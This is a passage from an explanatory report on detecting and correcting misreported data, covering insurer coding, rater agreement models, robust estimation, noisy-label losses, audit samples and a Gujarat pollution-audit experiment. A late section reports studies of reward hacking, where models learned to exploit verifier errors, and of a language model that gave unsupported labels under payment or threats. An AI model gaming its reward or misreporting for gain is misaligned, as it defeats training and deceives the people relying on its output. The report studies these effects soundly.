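| Protein-calorie malnutrition | Yes | 16.5 per cent | 5.4 to 24.1 |

Estimates for the eight paid diagnoses examined ranged from −1.7 to 21.4 per cent, and four were significantly above zero. Estimates for single insurers were less precise. Of the five reporters (the four largest insurers, with all the others combined as the fifth), only two had a rate significantly above zero for metastatic cancer.

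The results for unpaid diagnoses are encouraging, because a general difference between private and traditional patients would probably have affected them too. But there are only two such diagnoses, and the interval for delirium allows for a false share of 6 per cent.

A bigger problem is that insurers search harder for diagnoses that bring payment, and may find mild cases that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out. Suppose 5 per cent of patients without the diagnosis die, and an insurer reports 80 severe cases, of whom 30 per cent die, and 20 mild cases, of whom 15 per cent die. The death rate among reported cases is 27 per cent, so the apparent effect of the diagnosis is 22 points. If traditional Medicare records only severe cases, the clean effect is 25 points, and the method estimates that 12 per cent of the insurer's codes are false although all are true. Unpaid diagnoses would not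 reveal this error, because insurers have no reason to search for them. This explanation is more plausible for malnutrition than for metastatic cancer, which is harder to overlook. Treatment that saves lives would cause the same error.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. An insurer that invents diagnoses will probably assign them to people for whom they are believable, such as the frail. If people with false codes die at a rate of 15 per cent instead of 5, the estimated false share in the original example falls from 20 to 12 per cent. False codes in traditional Medicare would also lower the estimate, because they would make the clean effect too small. Zapzalka and colleagues assume that nobody in traditional Medicare has a reason to misreport, but Chang and colleagues had looked for misreporting there.

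The method also requires a consequence that is strong and hard to fake. When the effect is weak, m is the ratio of two small numbers and therefore very imprecise. Zapzalka and colleagues considered only diagnoses that raised the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points for this reason, which presumably excluded most diabetes codes.

### Inferring errors from agreement

If several people judge the same item, their agreement may reveal how accurate each of them is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe it as one of the most influential models for labels from many raters. Its key assumption is that, given the true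 answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

Suppose three raters answer yes/no questions, and each is right equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. Let u be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that u is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect rater. If their mistakes are independent, then for any two raters

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = u₁ × u₂.

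If A and B agree on 74 per cent of questions, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's u. A's u is 0.8, so A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C, without using any correct answers.

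But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains, swapping the two true answers leaves the data unchanged, so the analyst has to assume, for example, that a particular rater is better than chance.

With real data, Dawid and Skene's method alternates between two steps. It uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer to each question, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Reliable raters get more weight, so if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, one rater who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs two who are right 60 per cent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the procedure can settle on a wrong solution if it starts from a bad guess.

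This works well when a few raters are careless and their mistakes are unrelated, but it fails when raters share a bias. Suppose three raters always choose the longer of two answers, which is the better one 60 per cent of the time. A fourth reads both answers and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the better answer is longer or shorter. The fourth agrees with the other three on 58 per cent of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Because the three always agree with each other, the model's estimate of their accuracy is 100 per cent, while its estimate for the careful rater is 58 per cent. A developer who used these estimates to decide whom to keep would dismiss the most accurate rater.

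Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, prove that no method of this kind can always avoid such mistakes without some known answers. They consider raters who want the developer to think they are well informed, and who can all base their ratings on a "prejudice", a signal unrelated to the truth. For instance, teaching assistants might give higher grades for neat handwriting if they expect the others to do so.

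The proof compares two situations. In one, all the raters are informed and report honestly. In the other, they all report the prejudice, which produces the same pattern of labels. A method that uses only the labels has to treat the two groups alike, so it either accepts the prejudiced raters' reports or rejects the honest ones.

Agreement-based methods can even cause misreporting. If everyone else reports the prejudice, an informed rater who reports the truth will look unreliable, so she does better to report the prejudice too. Honest reporting by informed raters can also be stable. Della Penna and Reid leave open which outcome is more likely, and they ran no experiment to test this. They propose including a small set of questions with known answers, which expose some of the raters who report the prejudice. The method can then assess the remaining raters by whether they agree with those already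 exposed.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Language models now do much of this labelling, and they may be especially likely to share errors because developers train them on overlapping data. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what one can learn from a panel of models about how common something is, such as toxic comments, if the models' errors may depend on one another in any way. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because any pattern of answers could come from models that respond identically to toxic and harmless comments. Adding more models or asking the same model repeatedly doesn't narrow this range.

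Outside evidence about accuracy does help. Suppose checks against known answers show that a model flags at least 80 per cent of toxic comments and clears at least 90 per cent of harmless ones. If it flags 30 per cent of a new batch, the true share of toxic comments is at most 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, and at least (0.3 + 0.9 − 1)/0.9, or about 22 per cent. These bounds are valid however closely the models' errors are related, as long as the accuracy figures also apply to the new batch. In a test with three models, using each model's own accuracy figures roughly halved the width of the bounds compared with counting votes.

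Some researchers now use trusted labels with Dawid and Skene's method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as a starting point for estimating the error rates of two language models. Those labels are important because two raters produce only one agreement rate, which cannot determine two accuracies. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, held the answers fixed for a trusted subset with five independent annotations per item. If that subset relies on agreement among the five, any bias they shared would remain.

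There may be no single correct answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model assumes one true class per item. When people honestly disagree about which joke is funnier, the model treats the minority's preference as an error.

### A model as the second rater

Many data sets have only one label per item, so agreement between raters can't be measured. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, uses a model's predictions in place of a second rater. The developer trains a classifier on part of the data and applies it only to the rest. Suppose an item is labelled "cat". If the classifier gives "dog" a higher probability for this item than it typically does for items labelled "dog", the method counts the item as a probable dog. The method uses these counts to estimate how often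 each class is mistaken for another, and it produces a list of labels to check.

The method assumes that mistakes depend on an item's true class and not on the particular item. Like the reviews of disagreements in the third section, it finds scattered errors well but misses systematic lies that the classifier has learned.

More recent methods often train the classifier and estimate each rater's error rates together. Ibrahim and colleagues find that these combined systems often perform better than cleaning the labels first, possibly because they also use the content of each item. Using the content does not solve the problem of shared bias, since a classifier can easily learn a preference for long answers from the answers themselves. Chen and colleagues' bounds do not assume that errors are independent, but they give a less precise answer and require outside evidence.

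### Testing the assumptions

Each of the three main methods has a central assumption that allows some testing, but a different kind of error can pass each test.

| Method | Central assumption | Partial test | Error that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing reporters on similar cases | Recorded characteristics capture all relevant differences | Reporters should not differ on values that bring no reward | One reporter searches harder for real cases that pay |
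| Comparing consequences | A true case has the same effect in both sets of records | The false share should be zero for values that bring no reward | Reporters find milder cases of paid conditions |
| Agreement between raters | Mistakes are independent | Agreement rates among four or more raters should fit together | All raters share the same bias |

The test for raters uses the earlier equation. With four raters, the product for A and B times the product for C and D should equal the product for A and C times the product for B and D, since both equal the product of all four u's. Suppose A and B judge by length while C and D read carefully. The first is then 0.64 and the second about 0.03, so the developer knows that something is wrong, but not which pair to believe. If A, B and C all judge by length and only D reads carefully, both are 0.16, and the developer detects no problem even though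 three of the four raters are biased.

Zapzalka and colleagues' method allows another check when a condition has several consequences. For example, estimates of the false share based on deaths and on hospital admissions should agree. If they differ, at least one assumption is wrong or the estimates are too imprecise. Agreement would be only slightly reassuring, because people with mild cases are less likely to die and less likely to go to hospital, which could bias both estimates in the same direction.

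Simulated data can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold. Enache and Rose provide software that starts from older Americans' survey answers, adds false diagnoses and marks which ones it added. But whoever runs the simulation decides how the false diagnoses arise, so the simulation can't show how insurers choose them.

Checking even a modest number of reports against the truth would be more informative. If reviewers could establish the truth about 200 randomly chosen cancer codes and found 30 of them false, the 95 per cent interval for the false share would run from about 10 to 20 per cent. That interval is less than half as wide as the one Zapzalka and colleagues obtained from the records of more than a million people.

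## When can robust training recover the truth from misreported data?

Suppose ten reporters each report a quantity whose true value is 100. If two of them say 200 and the rest are honest, the mean is 120 and the median is 100. If all ten add 10, the mean and the median are both 110. Using the median instead of the mean removes the error in the first case but does not reduce it in the second.

Many robust training methods are more elaborate versions of the median. They limit the influence of reports that disagree with the rest, so they recover the truth only if enough reports are close to it.

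### A few large lies and many small ones

The standard model of bad data in robust statistics is Huber contamination, which comes from Peter Huber's work in the 1960s. A fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution P′ and the rest from the true distribution P, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εP′. With two liars among ten reporters, ε is 0.2.

An estimator's breakdown point measures how much misreporting it can withstand. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) defines it as the smallest share of observations that someone must replace to make the estimate arbitrarily unstable. Replacing one observation is enough to do this to the mean. For example, if one of ten reporters says 1 million, the mean exceeds 100,000. The median's breakdown point is about one half.

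A high breakdown point limits the error but doesn't remove it. The median was exactly right in the example only because the honest reporters all gave the same number. If honest reports instead follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and 20 per cent of all reporters say 200, the median is about 103. If 40 per cent say 200, it is about 110.

Shading fits a different model, Wasserstein contamination, in which every value may move as long as the average distance moved is small. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of hospitals whose different imaging techniques slightly alter every tissue image instead of producing a few outliers. By this measure the two liars distort the data more than the ten shaders do, moving the reports by 20 on average rather than 10, yet the median corrects only the liars' distortion.

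Chao and Dobriban also prove how well any estimator can do against shading. Let σ² be the variance of the true values and n the number of reports, and suppose that someone shifts every report by the same unknown amount, up to ε in either direction. The smallest expected squared error that any estimator can guarantee is

ε² + σ²/n,

and the ordinary mean achieves it. If ε is 10 and σ is 20, this comes to 104 with 100 reports and 100.04 with 10,000, so the typical error remains about 10 however many reports the developer collects. They prove a similar result for regression, where no method can guarantee better predictions than ordinary least squares.

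### Using what the reporters want

The theorem allows the shift to go either way, but we can often infer its direction from the reporters' incentives. If all the reporters gain from a higher figure and none would add more than 10, the shift lies between 0 and 10. Subtracting 5 from the mean then halves the largest possible bias. The investors in the first section could subtract all of the manager's exaggeration because they knew what she stood to gain and lose by lying.

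Subtracting a known bias from a report fails when the reporter can lie without penalty. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) studies a reporter who can send any dataset to a developer who can't check it. The developer wants to set a parameter at the value w that fits the true data, while the reporter wants it set at w + b. Both know b. If the developer subtracted b, the reporter would add 2b, and the developer would then have to subtract more. The developer instead considers which true datasets would lead such a reporter to send this report, rather than training directly on the corrupted data as in work on data poisoning.

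The developer can therefore trust only a vague message. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and b is 0.1, the reporter can credibly reveal only whether w is above or below 0.3. The developer then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When w is exactly 0.3, the reporter wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by lying about which range w is in. Aryal and colleagues prove that if b is 1/4 or more, the report carries no information.

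The prospects for recovering the truth are better when a model has several parameters. If the developer's prior beliefs are spread equally in every direction around their average, some information survives however large the bias is, because the reporter has no reason to lie about matters on which it and the developer agree. For example, a district that wants a high growth forecast may not care how the forecast divides growth between farming and industry.

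### Many reports from each source

A dishonest minority can do much less damage when each source supplies many examples. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a company that learns from millions of phones which word people mean by a particular typing error. Some users might coordinate to corrupt the company's suggestions. In the paper's model, each source sends a batch of k examples, and a fraction ε of the sources may send anything.

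Suppose hospitals report whether each patient had a complication, and a fifth of the hospitals lie. The developer pools the records without noting which hospital each came from, and 20 per cent of them show a complication. The true rate could be zero, if the liars invented every case, or 20 per cent, if their records are no different from the others. A guess of 10 per cent is wrong by 10 points either way.

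Large misreports are easier to detect when the hospital that sent each record is known. If the true rate is 20 per cent and each hospital sends 200 records, honest hospitals' rates would typically fall within about 3 percentage points of it, so a hospital that reports 60 per cent stands out. A dishonest hospital that wants to avoid detection can shift its rate by only a few points, and since only a fifth of the hospitals lie, the average moves by about a fifth of that shift.

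Qiao and Valiant prove a limit on what any method can achieve, even with an unlimited number of sources. Adding up the errors in the estimated shares of all possible answers, no method can reliably get the total below

2η + ε/√(2k),

where η is the largest distance between an honest source's own distribution and the one the developer wants to learn. For a yes/no answer the error in the rate is half this total, because every point too many for "yes" is also a point too few for "no". If η is zero and a fifth of the hospitals lie, the limit is half a percentage point with 200 records per hospital and 0.05 points with 20,000.

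Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit, but it is too slow when there are many possible answers, and they prove its accuracy only when fewer than one source in 900 lies. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a fast algorithm. In a simple case with three sources, one of which lies, the developer averages the two whose figures are closest to each other. If the liar is one of these two, its figures must be close to an honest source's, so it can't have distorted the average much.

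With many sources, the algorithm compares each batch with the median batch and randomly deletes batches, favouring those that deviate most, until the remaining disagreement is small. In simulations with up to 49 per cent of sources lying, it did nearly as well as a method that knew which sources were lying. At 50 per cent, the problem can't be solved without other information, because the liars' false reports can all agree with each other and nothing in the data shows which half is honest.

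The η term is the method's main weakness when reporters have a stake in the results. If every hospital counted as honest still hides complications in 1 per cent of its patients, the estimated complication rate can be one percentage point too low, and adding more hospitals or records will not correct it. Genuine differences between sources also count towards η, so an algorithm that deletes unusual batches could easily remove an honest insurer because its customers are sick. The method is therefore better suited to accidental errors, such as typing mistakes, than to diagnoses that reporters have a reason to misstate.

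### Correcting for known flip rates

A developer who knows how often reporters change each kind of label can correct for this in training and keep all the data. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly predictions fit the labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to alter the loss so that training on the reported labels is equivalent, on average, to training on the true ones.

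As in the third section, let *a* be the fraction of true "no" cases that reporters turn into "yes" and *b* the fraction of true "yes" cases that they turn into "no". Let L(yes) and L(no) be the losses that a given prediction would have if the label were "yes" or "no". The corrected losses are

- for a reported "yes": [(1 − *a*) × L(yes) − *b* × L(no)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)
- for a reported "no": [(1 − *b*) × L(no) − *a* × L(yes)] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

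If the local authority hides half of its contaminated wells and never reports a clean well as contaminated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5. The loss for a reported contaminated well becomes 2 × L(yes) − L(no), and the loss for a reported clean well stays L(no). Each reported contaminated well therefore counts as two contaminated wells minus one clean one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 wells are contaminated, so the authority reports 50 contaminated and 950 clean. The correction turns these into 2 × 50 = 100 contaminated wells and 950 − 50 = 900 clean ones, which are the true counts.

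The correction can fail when misreporting rates vary from case to case. In the earlier example, the second authority had contamination in 6 per cent of its wells and hid only a tenth of the cases. If each area has 1,000 wells, the two authorities together hide 56 of 160 contaminated wells, or 35 per cent. A developer who knows only this overall figure and sets *b* to 0.35 everywhere gets contamination rates of 7.7 per cent for the first area and 8.3 per cent for the second. The total is correct, but the second area still looks more contaminated, even though the true rates are 10 per cent in the first area and 6 per cent in the second.

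*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a more general loss that allows a different flip rate for each case. The developer then has to know all those rates, which, as Bekker and colleagues pointed out, it can't work out from the reports alone. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the rates as the bottleneck in applying such methods, even when the rates are constant. Incentives make the problem worse, because the rates will change when the reward does.

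The correction also becomes unstable when reports contain little information, as *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) points out. If reporters flip 45 per cent of labels in each direction, the denominator is 0.1, and a single reported "yes" counts as 5.5 "yes" cases minus 4.5 "no" cases. The correction is still right on average, but a few chance errors can dominate training.

### Choosing between answers with a few trusted values

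Trusted data can help even when most of the reports are false. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers data of which only a fraction α is genuine and the rest could be anything. If half the reports centre on 100 and half on 150, the reports alone aren't enough to tell which group is right. But an algorithm can produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and trusted data can help choose among them. The algorithm works because false data either resemble the genuine data too closely to move the answer far or differ enough to form their own clusters.

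A small set of verified values can then select the right candidate. The number of verified values needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list requires only a few more. In the example, if genuine values have a standard deviation of 10, one verified value of 104 would nearly settle the choice. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model.

Robust training doesn't help when all reporters distort their reports in the same direction. If the truth is 100 and all the reports centre on 110, none of the data are genuine. The method's list of candidate averages contains only 110, which doesn't match verified values that average 100. Even when most of the data are genuine, the method estimates the average only to within an error on the scale of the genuine data's standard deviation, so small distortions can remain. The developer can still use the verified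 values to measure how far the reports are from the truth.

### Combining reports with an audit sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a correction of this kind for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a large number of predictions from a machine-learning model. Reports can take the place of the predictions. The developer draws an audit sample, a random subset of the reports, and establishes their true values at extra cost. The estimate of the true average is

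(average of all reports) − (average excess of report over truth in the audit sample).

Suppose 10,000 reports average 110. The developer audits 100 of them at random and finds that they exceed the truth by 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The corrected estimate is 110 − 9 = 101, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is

101 ± 1.96 × √(5²/100 + s²/10,000),

where s is the standard deviation of the reports. If s is 20, the margin is about 1. If the true values vary about as much as the reports, the 100 audits alone would give a margin of 3.9, and the developer would need nearly 1,400 audits to match the combined estimate.

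Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. Using it doesn't require knowing who lies, why, or in which direction, and the lies can be any size. The margin of error depends on how much the lies vary, so if every reporter added exactly 9, a single audit would reveal the whole bias.

An audit sample is least useful against a few large lies. Suppose 2 per cent of the reporters each add 450 and the rest are honest. The mean excess is still 9, but its standard deviation is now 63, and the margin of error grows to about 12. More than one audit sample in eight would contain no liars, so the reports would appear accurate. So few lies would barely change the median of the reports.

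*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that prevents bad reports from making the estimate less precise than the audits alone. It multiplies every report by a weight λ before making the correction. Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 uses only the audits. Any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the reports are biased, and a suitable choice guarantees a variance no larger than that of the audits alone. For the 2 per cent of liars, a λ of about 0.1 reduces the margin from 12 to about 3.7.

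The same approach can correct the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. In the railway example of the third section, the railway effect estimated from the reports is 4.2 points. Audits would show that reports are too high by an average of 1.6 points in districts with railways and 0.4 in the others. Subtracting the difference of 1.2 points from the estimate gives the true effect, 3 points. With thousands of reports and 50 audits in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points. The developer would not need to know which districts had growth targets, and the correction would not remove any real growth that the targets caused.

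All of this depends on two conditions. The audits must be random, and they must themselves be honest.

If the developer audits only volunteers, who overstate by 3, the corrected estimate is 107 instead of 101. If she audits only the most suspicious reports, which overstate by 20, the estimate is 90. She can audit suspicious reports more often, but only if every report has a known chance of selection and she weights the results accordingly. If reporters can avoid an audit by losing their files, the random sample becomes a sample of volunteers again. Reporters also must not know beforehand which reports she will check, because they could then be honest in those and lie in the rest.

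An auditor who shares the reporters' interests does as much damage. If he records values 4 above the truth, the measured excess is 5 and the estimate becomes 105, with the same narrow margin. Ernst & Ernst's audit of thefts in Washington carried this risk because it relied partly on insured victims. Audits can also deter misreporting if they lead to penalties, but the correction works without penalties.

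### Wrong labels and rewards in large models

Older research on robust training mostly tested methods on labels that researchers had flipped at random, which are a poor guide to real errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a test for models that find names in text. In that test, real mistakes by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones, and robust methods fell short of the best achievable result.

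The largest body of recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models to reason. The model attempts a problem, and a program called a verifier compares its answer with a reference answer or runs its code against tests. Training rewards accepted answers, which makes the model more likely to produce them. The verifier has no incentive to misreport, but its mistakes are still relevant because they show what happens when errors follow a pattern.

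Gupta and Joshi (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent after training without errors. Not every model tolerates this much error, since a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were flipped. In theory, random errors multiply the speed of learning by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which is also the denominator in Natarajan and colleagues' formula.

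Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to a perfect verifier. Random errors, and the rejection of correct answers in a particular format, only delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at about 64 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without errors. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1 per cent, because the model had learned to write something like Python code and then give an arbitrary number. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because training can make a rare false acceptance common.

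Corrections for known error rates have had mixed results. One method that Gupta and Joshi describe sends about a tenth of rejected answers to a second verifier, estimates how many were correct, and adjusts the training to match. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers deliberately added format errors, but the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the same correction on wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. These errors depend on the question, since a model gets some questions wrong more often than others. The correction brought no consistent improvement, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Four other improved training methods did no better. With half the reference answers wrong, all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 per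 cent less accurate than ordinary training on correct ones.

Checking the labels helped more. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well when all the answers they train on are wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on wrong answers lowered scores on the mathematics test by 9 points. They also found human errors in 372 of 600 examples from a data set of database queries and corrected them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

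Occasional checks during training are less effective than the audit formula might suggest. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Egashira and colleagues ran some experiments that alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps meant that training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word. An audit sample measures errors in a fixed set of reports, whereas each round of training changes the answers and therefore how often the verifier is wrong.

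Evidence on labels that reporters falsify for gain is much thinner, and the closest example has a language model as the reporter. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations from short texts. When a text contained too little evidence, the correct label was "cannot determine", but the model named an occupation 17.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 29.3 per cent when the prompt included an offer of payment for answers other than "cannot determine", and to 25.7 per cent when it instead included a threat to remove annotators with low accuracy. The model seems to have recognised well-known people and answered from memory, and what it remembered was nearly always true. An audit that looked up each person's occupation would therefore pass most of these labels. Finding them would require checking whether the text supports the label.

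## Can audits, payments or the learning rule make honest reporting worthwhile?

An audit sample lets a developer correct false reports after they arrive. The checks can also deter false reports, but only if reporters know about the checks and lose something by failing one. If nobody can check the reports, a developer can still change how it pays reporters or how it fits the model to their reports.

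### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports violations may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test different audit rules (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put about half of 473 factories under the new rules and compared the two groups over two years.

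Under the old rules, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took them. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent of their readings lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit. Independent engineers who then took readings at the same factories found 59 per cent above the limit and only 19 per cent in that narrow range.

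The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

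Under the old rules, auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' to show compliance. The new rules cut this gap by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations below those of the comparison group. This evidence is weaker because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, which is barely significant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

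The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

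The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, although its timing was not random. But the pay can't be the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while an auditor who fell from the top pay band to the bottom one lost only 17,500. Reports had also improved in the first year, before accuracy pay existed. Auditors probably also feared losing future work or their licences.

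Gujarat changed its system in 2015. The regulator now requires random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers and auditors might eventually collude. The old arrangement resembles one in machine learning, where a company may buy labels from a contractor and let the contractor choose who checks them.

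### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty deters a lie if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain. The official in the first section gained 0.5 by adding half a point to his growth figure. If auditors catch him one time in ten, the penalty has to be at least 5.

The gain from detecting misreports depends on what the reporter could achieve honestly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who falls short of the score she needs. She can earn a professional credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake her savings at a cost of 0.2. If the lender catches her faking, she loses the loan and pays a penalty, which leaves her 2 worse off than if the fake had succeeded. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, faking costs her 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she fakes. With a 40 per cent chance,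 it costs 1.0, so she earns the credential. She switches at 20 per cent, where the two options cost the same.

In this example, raising detection above 20 per cent deters nobody else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that it can even do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. The lender could get the same deterrence from rare checks with heavy penalties or frequent checks with light ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with heavy penalties, while someone weighing everyone's welfare prefers frequent checks with light ones.

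Audits have an advantage over the smaller coefficients that researchers have proposed for Medicare, because a large enough penalty lets the developer keep the accurate weight on an easily faked feature. But harsher controls can increase misreporting if they also raise the reward for a good figure, as in the model of crime reporting.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main model assumes that an audit is as likely to expose a small lie as a large one. That is plausible for a forged document but not for shading, because emissions vary from day to day and a single reading slightly below the engineers' isn't proof of misreporting. Shading is easier to detect in an average. Suppose honest readings differ from the engineers' by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and an auditor shades every reading down by 0.3. The average of 100 comparisons has a standard error of only 0.1, so a shift of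 0.3 is detectable. Gujarat's accuracy pay depended on averages of this kind. Penalties for average bias can therefore deter shading that penalties for single wrong reports would miss.

### Too few audits

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that can afford only a limited number of audits. It gives a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold, and the score depends partly on what applicants report about themselves. The benefit is worth 1. An applicant whom the agency catches lying loses it and pays a fine c, so a lie that would otherwise succeed brings an expected gain of

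1 − (1 + c) × (probability of an audit).

With a fine of 4, auditing 20 per cent of such claims is enough to remove the gain.

The agency's best policy in this setting is to skip audits for any applicant who would qualify whatever the truth about the self-reported facts, and to audit everyone else above the threshold with equal probability. If it concentrated its audits on one kind of claim, liars would switch to whichever claim it audited least, because every successful lie brings the same benefit and takes no effort to tell.

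Choosing whom to audit is much harder when the benefit is scarce, for example when an agency gives 50 flats to the 50 applicants with the highest scores. Catching one liar passes a flat to the next applicant, and the chance of gaining from a lie depends on what everyone else reports. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even with four applicants. Auditing all the winners with equal probability is a reasonable substitute. If the fine is worth as much as a flat, 25 audits are enough to keep everyone honest, since (1 + 1) × 25/50 = 1. With only 10 audits, the gain from lying may be larger than under the best policy by up to 0.6 of a flat's value. With no audits, the agency can ensure honesty only by ignoring what applicants say about themselves.

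These results cover only whether one applicant would gain by lying while the others tell the truth. They don't rule out a second outcome in which everybody lies. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them qualify, the fine is 4 and the agency can afford 25 audits. If the others are honest, a lone liar joins 100 genuine claimants and faces an audit with a probability of about 25 per cent, so she loses 0.24 on average by lying. If all 1,000 claim to qualify, the probability falls to 2.5 per cent, and each liar gains about 0.88 on average. A budget large enough to deter a few liars can be far too small once lying is common. The agency could instead promise to audit a quarter of all claims, however many arrive. If applicants believed the promise, the agency would need only about 25 audits, but it might have to show that it could pay for 250 before they believed it.

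### When the truth arrives later

Some true values become known without an audit. For example, a lender that asks an analyst how likely a borrower is to default eventually learns whether the borrower defaulted. It can then pay the analyst by a proper scoring rule, a formula that makes her expected payment highest when she reports what she believes.

Let r be the probability she reports and x the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (x − r)². If she believes that the probability is q, she expects

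1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when r equals q. If q is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.79 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.70. If the lender instead paid 1 minus the plain distance between report and outcome, an honest report would earn 0.58 on average and a report of 1 would earn 0.70, so she would exaggerate.

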